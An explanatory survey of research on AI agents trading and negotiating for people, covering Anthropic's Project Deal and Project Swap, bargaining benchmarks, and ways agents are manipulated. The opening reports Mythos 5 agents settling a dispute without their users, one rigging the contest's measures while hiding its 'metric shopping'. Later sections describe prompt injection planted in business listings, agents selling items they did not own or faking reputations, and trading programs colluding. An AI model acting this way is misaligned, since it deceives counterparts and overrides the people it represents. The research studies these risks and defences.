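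In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter without involving a person. They agreed that whichever agent's language produced the fastest program would keep the server. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its side, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". It won, and the other two agents accepted the result and withdrew.

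This was a far better way to end a fight than sabotage. But the winner had shaped the rules to suit itself, which is a form of strategic manipulation. The losers had abandoned their users' instructions, and nobody had asked those users whether they accepted the contest.

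## Claude agents that traded goods for Anthropic employees

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week without asking them to approve any of the deals. They gave up their say voluntarily, unlike the users whose agents lost the speed contest that ended the Mythos 5 agents' fight over a server. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes what the agents bought and sold, and who did worse.

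### How the market worked

Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary language. Nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic does not recommend running agents this way outside an experiment.

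One volunteer asked for an agent that talked like an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent advertised for a bicycle of any kind, and a colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65.

In the market whose deals were honoured, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners then met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Most were satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. Their satisfaction does not show that the agents bargained well. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that people who use an agent weigh the quality of a decision against the effort they save, so someone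 who hates haggling may be happy with a mediocre price.

### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran four markets at once, with the same volunteers, belongings and instructions. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The volunteers learned about the different models, and which market was real, only after answering a survey.

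Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could compare how the same person did with each. The last column of the table below gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

| | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| **Chance that an item sells** | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
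| **Price received for the same item** | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| **Price paid for the same item** | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

The price estimates rely on 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. The median price was $12, so a gap of about $2.50 is large. Volunteers averaged between five and six deals each, which makes the difference about $14 on a budget of $100. Some of the difference may come from choosing better deals rather than haggling better, because the agents decided which trades to pursue.

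Prices for individual items could differ much more. The broken bike that Opus sold for $65 sold for $38 to the same buyer when Haiku was selling. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several interested agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

A better price for one volunteer was a worse price for another. If a sale between two Haiku agents is the baseline, and the two estimates simply add up, the price of an item changes as follows:

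| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku sells** | $0 | −$2.45 |
| **Opus sells** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the price ends up almost where it began. Suppose Opus costs each owner $1 more per deal. Each owner then gains by upgrading, whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, both are worse off than if they had kept Haiku. The coffee shops faced the same dilemma. Here, the extra $1 from each owner goes to the models' developer. Hadfield and Koh point out more generally that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people have bought.

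There is no sign that weaker agents reduced trade overall. The real market produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199 each, even though two of them contained many Haiku agents. The Opus agents' extra deals would be a real gain if they were additional sales, because a sale that suits both sides creates value, but the Opus agents may mostly have reached good deals before the Haiku agents did.

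The volunteers were colleagues who would soon meet to hand over the goods. One told the interviewer that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". The volunteers were also spending money that Anthropic had given them. Strangers with more at stake would probably push their agents harder, which could widen the gap between strong and weak models. Both models came from one developer, so the experiment cannot be used to predict what happens when agents from different developers deal with each other.

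### What an agent learns in five minutes

When one volunteer collected his goods, he found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had matched his taste exactly, but no one had told it what he owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well agents understood the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor, with the goal of getting everyone a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's.

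The agent and its owner agreed on which book was better in 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs of ten books, or about 27 pairs. An agent that guessed would agree on half, so the chat took the agents only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect match, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short chat. An agent with that ranking can trade flawlessly and still get a book its owner would not have chosen.

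The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. Interviewing the owners for longer might therefore have helped more than using better negotiators. This may not apply to a firm buying steel, because the firm can specify the grade and tonnage it wants, while few people can specify what makes them enjoy a novel.

### Bargaining measured against theory

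A contest between two models cannot reveal mistakes that both make. In the $65 bicycle sale, the buyer's agent, also Opus, had advertised that it had up to $100 to spend and that a bike was its last hope. A shrewd seller would have held out for more than $65. Kasbah's agents also revealed their position, but only when another agent asked.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, instead compared agents with a theoretical standard. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a contract that set a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The standard was a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best offer given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs sensibly after every offer it receives. This is a fairer benchmark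 than the full gains from trade, because private information can make some loss unavoidable even for perfect negotiators.

The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint profit, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If each extra round reduced a deal's value by 10 per cent, a contract signed in the third round would be worth 81 per cent of what it would have been worth in the first. At the rates Liang and Xu used, delay cost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible profit. They treat this result as a stress test, since two programs can exchange three offers in very little time, but the loss would be real if each round had to wait for a manager's approval.

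In 19.2 per cent of the weakest models' negotiations, one side accepted a contract on which it lost money, even though the prompt contained the formula for its profit. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found that agents in consumer markets sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. A few lines of code that calculate the profit and block any loss would prevent such contracts. Commercial systems often include checks of this kind, but Liang and Xu left them out to see what the models would do unaided.

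More capable models created more value, but they did not always keep more of it. On average, the buyer got 40 per cent of the joint profit when both agents came from OpenAI, 50 per cent when both came from Google, and 70 per cent when both were Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen models seem to bargain weakly as sellers. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent of the joint profit when it sold to the other companies' strongest models, while Google's kept 48 per cent.

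Among models from the same company, the stronger model did better, as in Project Deal. When the buyer used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. But a firm that buys the most capable model may still do worse than a rival with a weaker model from another developer, and it may do well as a buyer and badly as a seller.

Part of the difference comes from the conversation itself. When Liang and Xu limited negotiations between GPT-5-mini agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, so something in the agents' conversation had been helping the seller.

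### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some Project Deal volunteers asked for a tough negotiator. One wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which volunteers had given aggressive instructions, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

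Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. Project Deal alone can't establish this for buyers. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, but the reported significance level implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so they could have been saving $3 an item, more than Opus saved its owners. Project Swap provides better evidence, as Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again made more difference to how well an agent negotiated.

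Other researchers have found that an agent's results depend a good deal on its principal. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had different people write prompts for the same model. According to Liang and Xu, the agents' results reproduced and even amplified the differences between their principals. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in tension with its own finding, and adds that people's demographic characteristics and ways of prompting both affected the results. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran an open competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations. The strategy in the prompt was a main reason some agents did better than others.

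Differences in how the agents got their instructions may explain much of the disagreement. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone with similar questions and Anthropic produced the prompts, so volunteers who were bad at writing prompts were not at a disadvantage. When people write their own prompts, their skill directly affects the deals they get. Interviews could therefore be a simple way to narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled principals, though they would not help someone who names too low an asking price.

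Liang and Xu found one instruction with a very large effect, which was how patient an agent should be. The reason comes from a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum and each knows the other's discount factor. The party that proposes first gets the share

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own discount factor per round and δ₂ is the other party's. If both are 0.9, the first party gets about 53 per cent. If its owner tells its agent to act as though δ₁ were 0.95, the share rises to 69 per cent, although waiting costs the owner exactly as much as before.

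Among the factors Liang and Xu varied in their negotiations, these patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how the profit was divided. This is strategic delegation, and it could work because the prompts told both agents how patient each side was. The agents in Project Deal could not see each other's instructions, which may be another reason telling them to bargain hard achieved so little.

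### Which losses an owner can see

An owner can lose because the agent misread the owner's wishes, because it bargained badly, or because the other side had a stronger agent.

When an agent misreads what its owner wants, the mistake is the easiest kind to notice because the owner receives the wrong thing. The man who ended up with two identical snowboards could see the error without any statistics. But owners see only what their own agent obtained, so a Project Swap participant who received a tolerable book may never learn that a much better one was also up for trade.

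Owners can spot bad bargaining when it breaks a limit they know. A firm can compare a contract with its own costs, and a shopper can see that an agent has overspent. But a poor deal that stays within those limits looks like a good one. Suppose the owner of the folding bike would have accepted $30. A sale at $38 beats that by $8, and the owner can't tell from the sale that the same buyer would have paid $65.

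A loss from facing a stronger agent is even harder to detect, because the owner would have to know what a different agent would have achieved in the same negotiation. The Project Deal volunteers had that information, because Anthropic showed them before the survey what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. They still rated deals made by Opus and Haiku agents as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant that the deal favoured neither side. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could be due to chance.

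Anthropic takes this to mean that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. That is probably right, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The average can be near 4 even when deals are unfair, if they are unfair in opposite directions. The survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant.

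Ordinary customers would know much less than these volunteers, since they would see only one result instead of four. Anthropic used 782 deals, with many items sold more than once, to measure a gap of about $2.50. Someone who makes five or six deals could not reliably detect a gap that small. A company that makes thousands of purchases a year could copy the method by randomly assigning two models to similar purchases and comparing the prices. Large buyers will therefore probably discover that their agent is weak long before households do.

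## How one party manipulates another party's agent

In Project Deal, owners with weaker agents got worse prices even though nobody tried to deceive those agents. A party that does try to mislead an agent can take much more from the agent's owner. The party may exploit the agent's haste, its trust in what others say, or the rules of the market, and each of these weaknesses needs its own defence.

### A market for tacos and contractors

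*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent receives a request, such as one for crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, writes to businesses, receives priced offers and pays for one. At first it has no information about what each business charges or provides, and the businesses' agents have none about its budget.

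A purchase succeeds only if it includes everything the customer asked for. The customer's gain is

gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 for a complete match and 0 for anything less, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a complete match at $17 is worth 40 − 17 = $23 to the customer. Dinner for $15 at a restaurant without live music counts as a loss of $15. Bansal and colleagues measured welfare by adding up these gains over all customers. Businesses' profits did not count.

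When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare fell when agents had to write their own searches, and fell further with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced it by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not choose better.

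### Taking the first offer

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting the first of three 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when it hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Kasbah's simple agents had the same bias in 1996.

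Taking the first offer does not hurt a customer if the later ones are no better, so these percentages alone do not prove harm. The fall in welfare with longer lists suggests that some customers were harmed. Bansal and colleagues think an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. A business can exploit agents' tendency to take the first offer without lying, because replying quickly wins more customers than cooking better or charging less.

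The figures for individual models are out of date because their developers have since released much stronger models. GPT-5 was also run with minimal reasoning. The preference for whatever comes first seems to have persisted. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shoppers, still found a strong bias toward the first option. *PriceBench* (2026), a September test of booking agents, can measure a model's preferences only if the model overcomes the first-offer effect.

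A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. The agent would still read one offer first, so its owner could also have it choose twice, the second time with the order reversed, and look again if the choices differ.

### False credentials and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some invented awards and certificates, some exaggerated their popularity, and some raised false alarms about their competitors' hygiene. Others used *prompt injection*, which is text written so that a language model reading it will take it as an instruction. The basic version was an instruction to customers' agents to choose the business, and the strong version was a fake emergency notice warning them away from its rivals.

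| Customer's agent | False credentials, popularity or alarms | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| **GPT-4.1** | Little effect | Little effect |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version |
| **GPT-4o** | More payments to the manipulator | Often took all payments |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | More payments to the manipulator | Often took all payments |
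| **Qwen3-4B** | More payments to the manipulator | Often took all payments |

GPT-4o was the oldest of these models and the last two are small, so crude attacks were already becoming less effective against the best models in late 2025. They still threaten a firm that saves money by running its purchasing on a small model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all the attacks but often took the first offer, so resisting lies did not make an agent a good shopper.

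Ordinary marketing may influence current agents more than crude attacks do. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect of a marketing cue as the price increase it can offset. If an agent is equally likely to buy a plain kettle at $30 and one labelled a bestseller at $33, the label is worth $3 to the seller. The paper found that agents respond to some cues and not others, and that their pattern of responses differs from people's. Different models partly share this pattern, so a seller that finds a cue that works on one company's agent can expect it to work on some others.

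A marketplace can check a claimed award with the body that supposedly gave it. Prompt injection is harder to check because an instruction contains no factual claim to compare with a record. If an injected instruction fools the model, a spending limit enforced by separate software still holds, but the agent may choose a worse restaurant within the budget.

### One liar among four informants

In August 2026 Anthropic tested whether agents notice that a source is lying. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable.

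Suppose route A really allows 30 miles an hour and route B allows 40. Two honest scouts report 30 for route A, and the liar reports 90. An agent that trusts all three averages their reports to 50 and takes route A, the slower route. A careful agent would notice that the liar's report contradicts the other two and ignore that scout from then on.

As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Newer models did better in all four scenarios Anthropic tried. A supplier in Vending-Bench that received an invented quote had no second report to compare it with, and would have needed to see the other supplier's invoice to check it.

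Making agents more suspicious of everyone would lead them to ignore some true reports. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had a fact, unknown to the others, that pointed to the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that dismisses every report that differs from the majority would reject the lying scout's report, but it would also ignore the one colleague who is right. A record of which sources have been right before would help in both cases, but agents from two firms have no such record when they first meet.

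### Planted market information

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tried to manipulate one seller's agent by editing the market information it received. The edits gave the agent no instructions and did not have to change any numbers. The market came from Calvano and colleagues' experiments, with language models as sellers. Some edits changed the format of a rival's prices, for example from 1.47 to 147 cents. Others changed the order in which the sellers appeared or added a sentence of commentary.

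The most damaging sentence described a stagnating market with weakening demand. Demand had not changed, and the agent's instructions already specified it. With Gemma-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, the sentence lowered the sellers' profit gain from −0.15 to −3.84. In this market, that means the average seller went from earning about 0.21 per period to losing about 0.22, so at least one seller must have sold below cost.

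A rival that planted the sentence would suffer too, because almost nobody buys from a competitor that charges enough to make a profit when the target sells at half its cost. The attack would therefore suit a buyer, or a rival rich enough to wait until the target went bankrupt. Other edits raised the profit gain instead. Changing the format of prices raised it by 1.28 on average for Llama-8B, Meta's small model.

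Larger models were not consistently safer. The sentence changed the profit gain by 0.72 with the smallest Qwen model, 1.39 with the next size up and 0.35 with the largest, but by 1.88 with the large Llama-70B. All these models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size for a current pricing agent. Lee and Park suggest that an attacker could reach the agent through a company that formats price data or supplies market commentary, but they have no evidence that any firm does this.

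They tested two defences. The first deleted the commentary and converted some price formats to a standard one before the agent read the text. This completely removed the effect of the tested sentences. It worked so well partly because the commentary carried a fixed label and contained nothing useful. In a real market, news that demand is falling may be true, and an agent that never sees it will price badly.

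The second defence limited the prices the agent could set. The prompt and a separate program both required the price to be at least equal to cost, within 15 per cent of the previous price, and between 1.00 and 2.50. This helped only partly. Under these rules, a price of 1.80 can still fall in four rounds to 1.00, where a seller in this market earns nothing.

### False listings and borrowed trust

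A seller can also mislead buyers about the goods. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents bought and sold for invented people. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market, put a different model in charge of 20 agents in each copy, and ran the copies for another week. The 20 agents received ordinary instructions to trade honestly, the same instructions with sales targets and deadlines, or additional orders to exploit other traders. The simulator recorded each item's owner and condition, so the researchers could check the sellers' claims.

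The table gives the share of agreed sales that went through even though the seller did not have the item available or had overstated its condition.

| Seller's agent | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 19.7% | 41.4% |
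| **All five** | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.4 obeyed a dishonest owner far more readily than the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini's figures also hardly changed, but not because it was honest. Under both sets of instructions, it tried to list 22 items it did not own.

A buyer can lose out even when nobody intends to cheat. Under ordinary instructions, all five models sometimes promised the same item to several buyers. Deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, even though the instructions still told the agents to be honest. The simulated platform allowed this because it did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Reserving the item would limit what a seller's agent could commit to and would work equally well against fraud and carelessness.

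Agents also claimed reputations they did not have. Traders received such claims 282 times in the three original 30-day markets and never acted on them. The agents could look up one another's profiles, which may explain why these lies failed while lies about goods succeeded. A buyer's agent could also inspect an item before confirming a sale in person, but the simulated inspection only returned the quality value stored with the listing.

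The orders to exploit others raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items that the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that an inspection would reveal the fault and the buyer would refuse the item. This removed almost all the profit from cheating, leaving earnings of $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under the orders to exploit. Real inspections miss some faults, and a buyer cannot inspect goods that arrive by post. Under the orders to exploit, 14 bad sales remained after the recalculation, and all of them were shipped.

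A seller of shipped goods can put money at stake. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods whose quality only the sellers knew. When the only check on sellers was ratings, which came after the sale and took time to appear, the agents learned to exploit the system.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a *warrant*, a deposit that the seller loses if a buyer proves the advertisement false. The buyer receives the deposit, minus the cost of the challenge, and so has a reason to check. Suppose a good item costs 6 to make, a poor one costs 2, and anything advertised as good sells for 10. An honest seller earns 4 and a liar earns 8. With a deposit of 7, a liar who is caught earns 1. Warrants reduced deception in the simulation, even when messages put sellers under financial pressure.

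Real markets for agents have often lacked such protection. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, cites an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform had paid one another over $3 million without escrow or verification.

### One bidder under two names

In 2004 Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara showed that a bidder can exploit an auction by posing as several people, even if no bidder with a single identity gains by lying about values. The auction extends Vickrey's rule to several items. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total value, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others could have had.

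Suppose an online marketplace auctions two advertising spaces, a banner and a sidebar. South's campaign needs both, so either space alone is worth nothing to South, while the pair is worth 8. North values each space at 5 and the pair at 10.

If North bids honestly under its own name, it wins both spaces. Without North, South would have won them and gained 8, so North pays 8 and makes a profit of 2. North cannot do better with any other bid under one name.

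Now North enters as two separate firms, each bidding 5 for one space. Together they still outbid South. Without the first firm, South would win both spaces, worth 8. With the first firm present, South gets nothing and the second firm gets a space worth 5. The first firm therefore pays 8 − 5 = 3. The second pays 3 for the same reason, so North pays 6 in total instead of 8. If each firm bids 8, each pays 8 − 8 = 0, and North gets both spaces free.

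| North's bids | North pays | North's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **One name, 10 for both** | 8 | 2 |
| **Two names, 5 each** | 6 | 4 |
| **Two names, 8 each** | 0 | 10 |

The trick can also give the spaces to the wrong shop. If each space were worth only 3 to North, South should win, but North could still take both without paying by using two false firms that bid 8 each. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no efficient, voluntary auction of this kind can remove every gain from false names.

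The practical defence is to verify identities. Pretending to be two companies used to take some effort, but a program can now open a thousand accounts in an afternoon. According to Mao and colleagues, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain combines identity checks for agents with spending limits and a way to withdraw an agent's authority, but few systems used it in early 2026. Besides checking that agents are genuine, the auctioneer needs to know which principal each one represents, because North could register two genuine agents.

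### Do agents report truthfully when truth pays?

Many markets, such as the one that matches new doctors with hospitals, do not use prices to match people. Their rules are often designed so that participants do best by reporting their preferences honestly, but this helps only if they do so. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested several such rules with language models reporting preferences on people's behalf.

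The best-known rule is *deferred acceptance*. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A hospital may drop someone it was keeping if an applicant it prefers applies, and the process ends when nobody has a new application to make.

Suppose a doctor prefers City hospital to County hospital but expects City to reject her. If hospitals filled their places permanently in the first round, she might do better to rank County first. Under deferred acceptance, she loses nothing by ranking City first, because if City rejects her, she can still apply to County and displace an applicant it ranks lower. Honest ranking is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for the side that applies, so a hospital may still gain by misreporting its preferences.

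People often miss this. In experiments that Hoshino and colleagues cite, between 30 and 72 per cent of participants reported their preferences truthfully under deferred acceptance. Language models did so at substantially higher rates. Matching by rules also generally gave more stable and efficient results than letting the agents negotiate freely.

However, the agents' honesty did not closely follow the incentives. A variant of deferred acceptance that gives applicants better places can reward lying, but the models were also much more truthful under it than people were. *Top trading cycles*, a rule in which participants swap places in rings, never rewards lying, but it did not always produce more truthful reports than that variant. The models may simply report the preferences they receive, without working out whether lying would help. If so, their honesty under a rule that rewards lying could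 disappear as soon as a principal asks for a strategic report. A rule that never rewards lying is still the safer choice.

### Speculators that exploit trend followers

A party can manipulate an agent without messaging it if the agent responds predictably to prices. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes simulations, run with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which trading programs learned to do this. The programs used Q-learning with added planning, which let them predict how today's trades would affect later prices.

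Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from $100 to $110. Two programs that know this buy until the price reaches $114. Trend followers, who buy whatever has been rising, then push the price to $120. The programs sell to them at these high prices. The share then falls back to $110, and the trend followers lose as much as the programs gain.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why such a plan is hard to sustain. Once the price is far above the true value, each program has an incentive to sell before the other. If one breaks the plan early, no large bubble forms, and the other has little opportunity to punish it. The programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, through rules triggered by price movements. Simpler Q-learning programs that could not plan colluded by trading less aggressively on their information, and did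 not create bubbles.

The result depends on the market having only a few informed speculators, strong demand from trend followers, and limits on how much other investors can bet against a false price. If those other investors had enough money, they would sell as soon as the share passed $110 and stop the bubble. The strategy would also be less profitable if trend followers learned from their losses.

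Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory does not change how the programs behave. That removes one objection to the Vending-Bench results, but a program can still be used in a market unlike the one it trained in, and pricing programs have stopped colluding after such a move. Researchers also cannot easily look for these strategies in market data, because the data do not identify the algorithm behind each trade.

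Regulators usually look for communication or intent before they act against manipulation, and these programs have neither. Goldstein suggests this approach may have to change. The owner of a trend-following agent can already limit losses by capping how much the agent may buy after a sharp rise, whether or not anyone planned the rise.
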